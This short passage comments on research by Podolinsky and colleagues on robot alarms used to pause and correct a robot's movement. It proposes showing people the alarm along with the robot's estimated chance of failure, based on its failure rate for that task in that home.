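Podolinsky and colleagues used their alarms to pause the robot and correct its movement, but did not test whether people understood the alarms. A display for people could show the alarm along with the robot's chance of failing after it. To calculate that chance, the robot would need its failure rate for that kind of task in that home.
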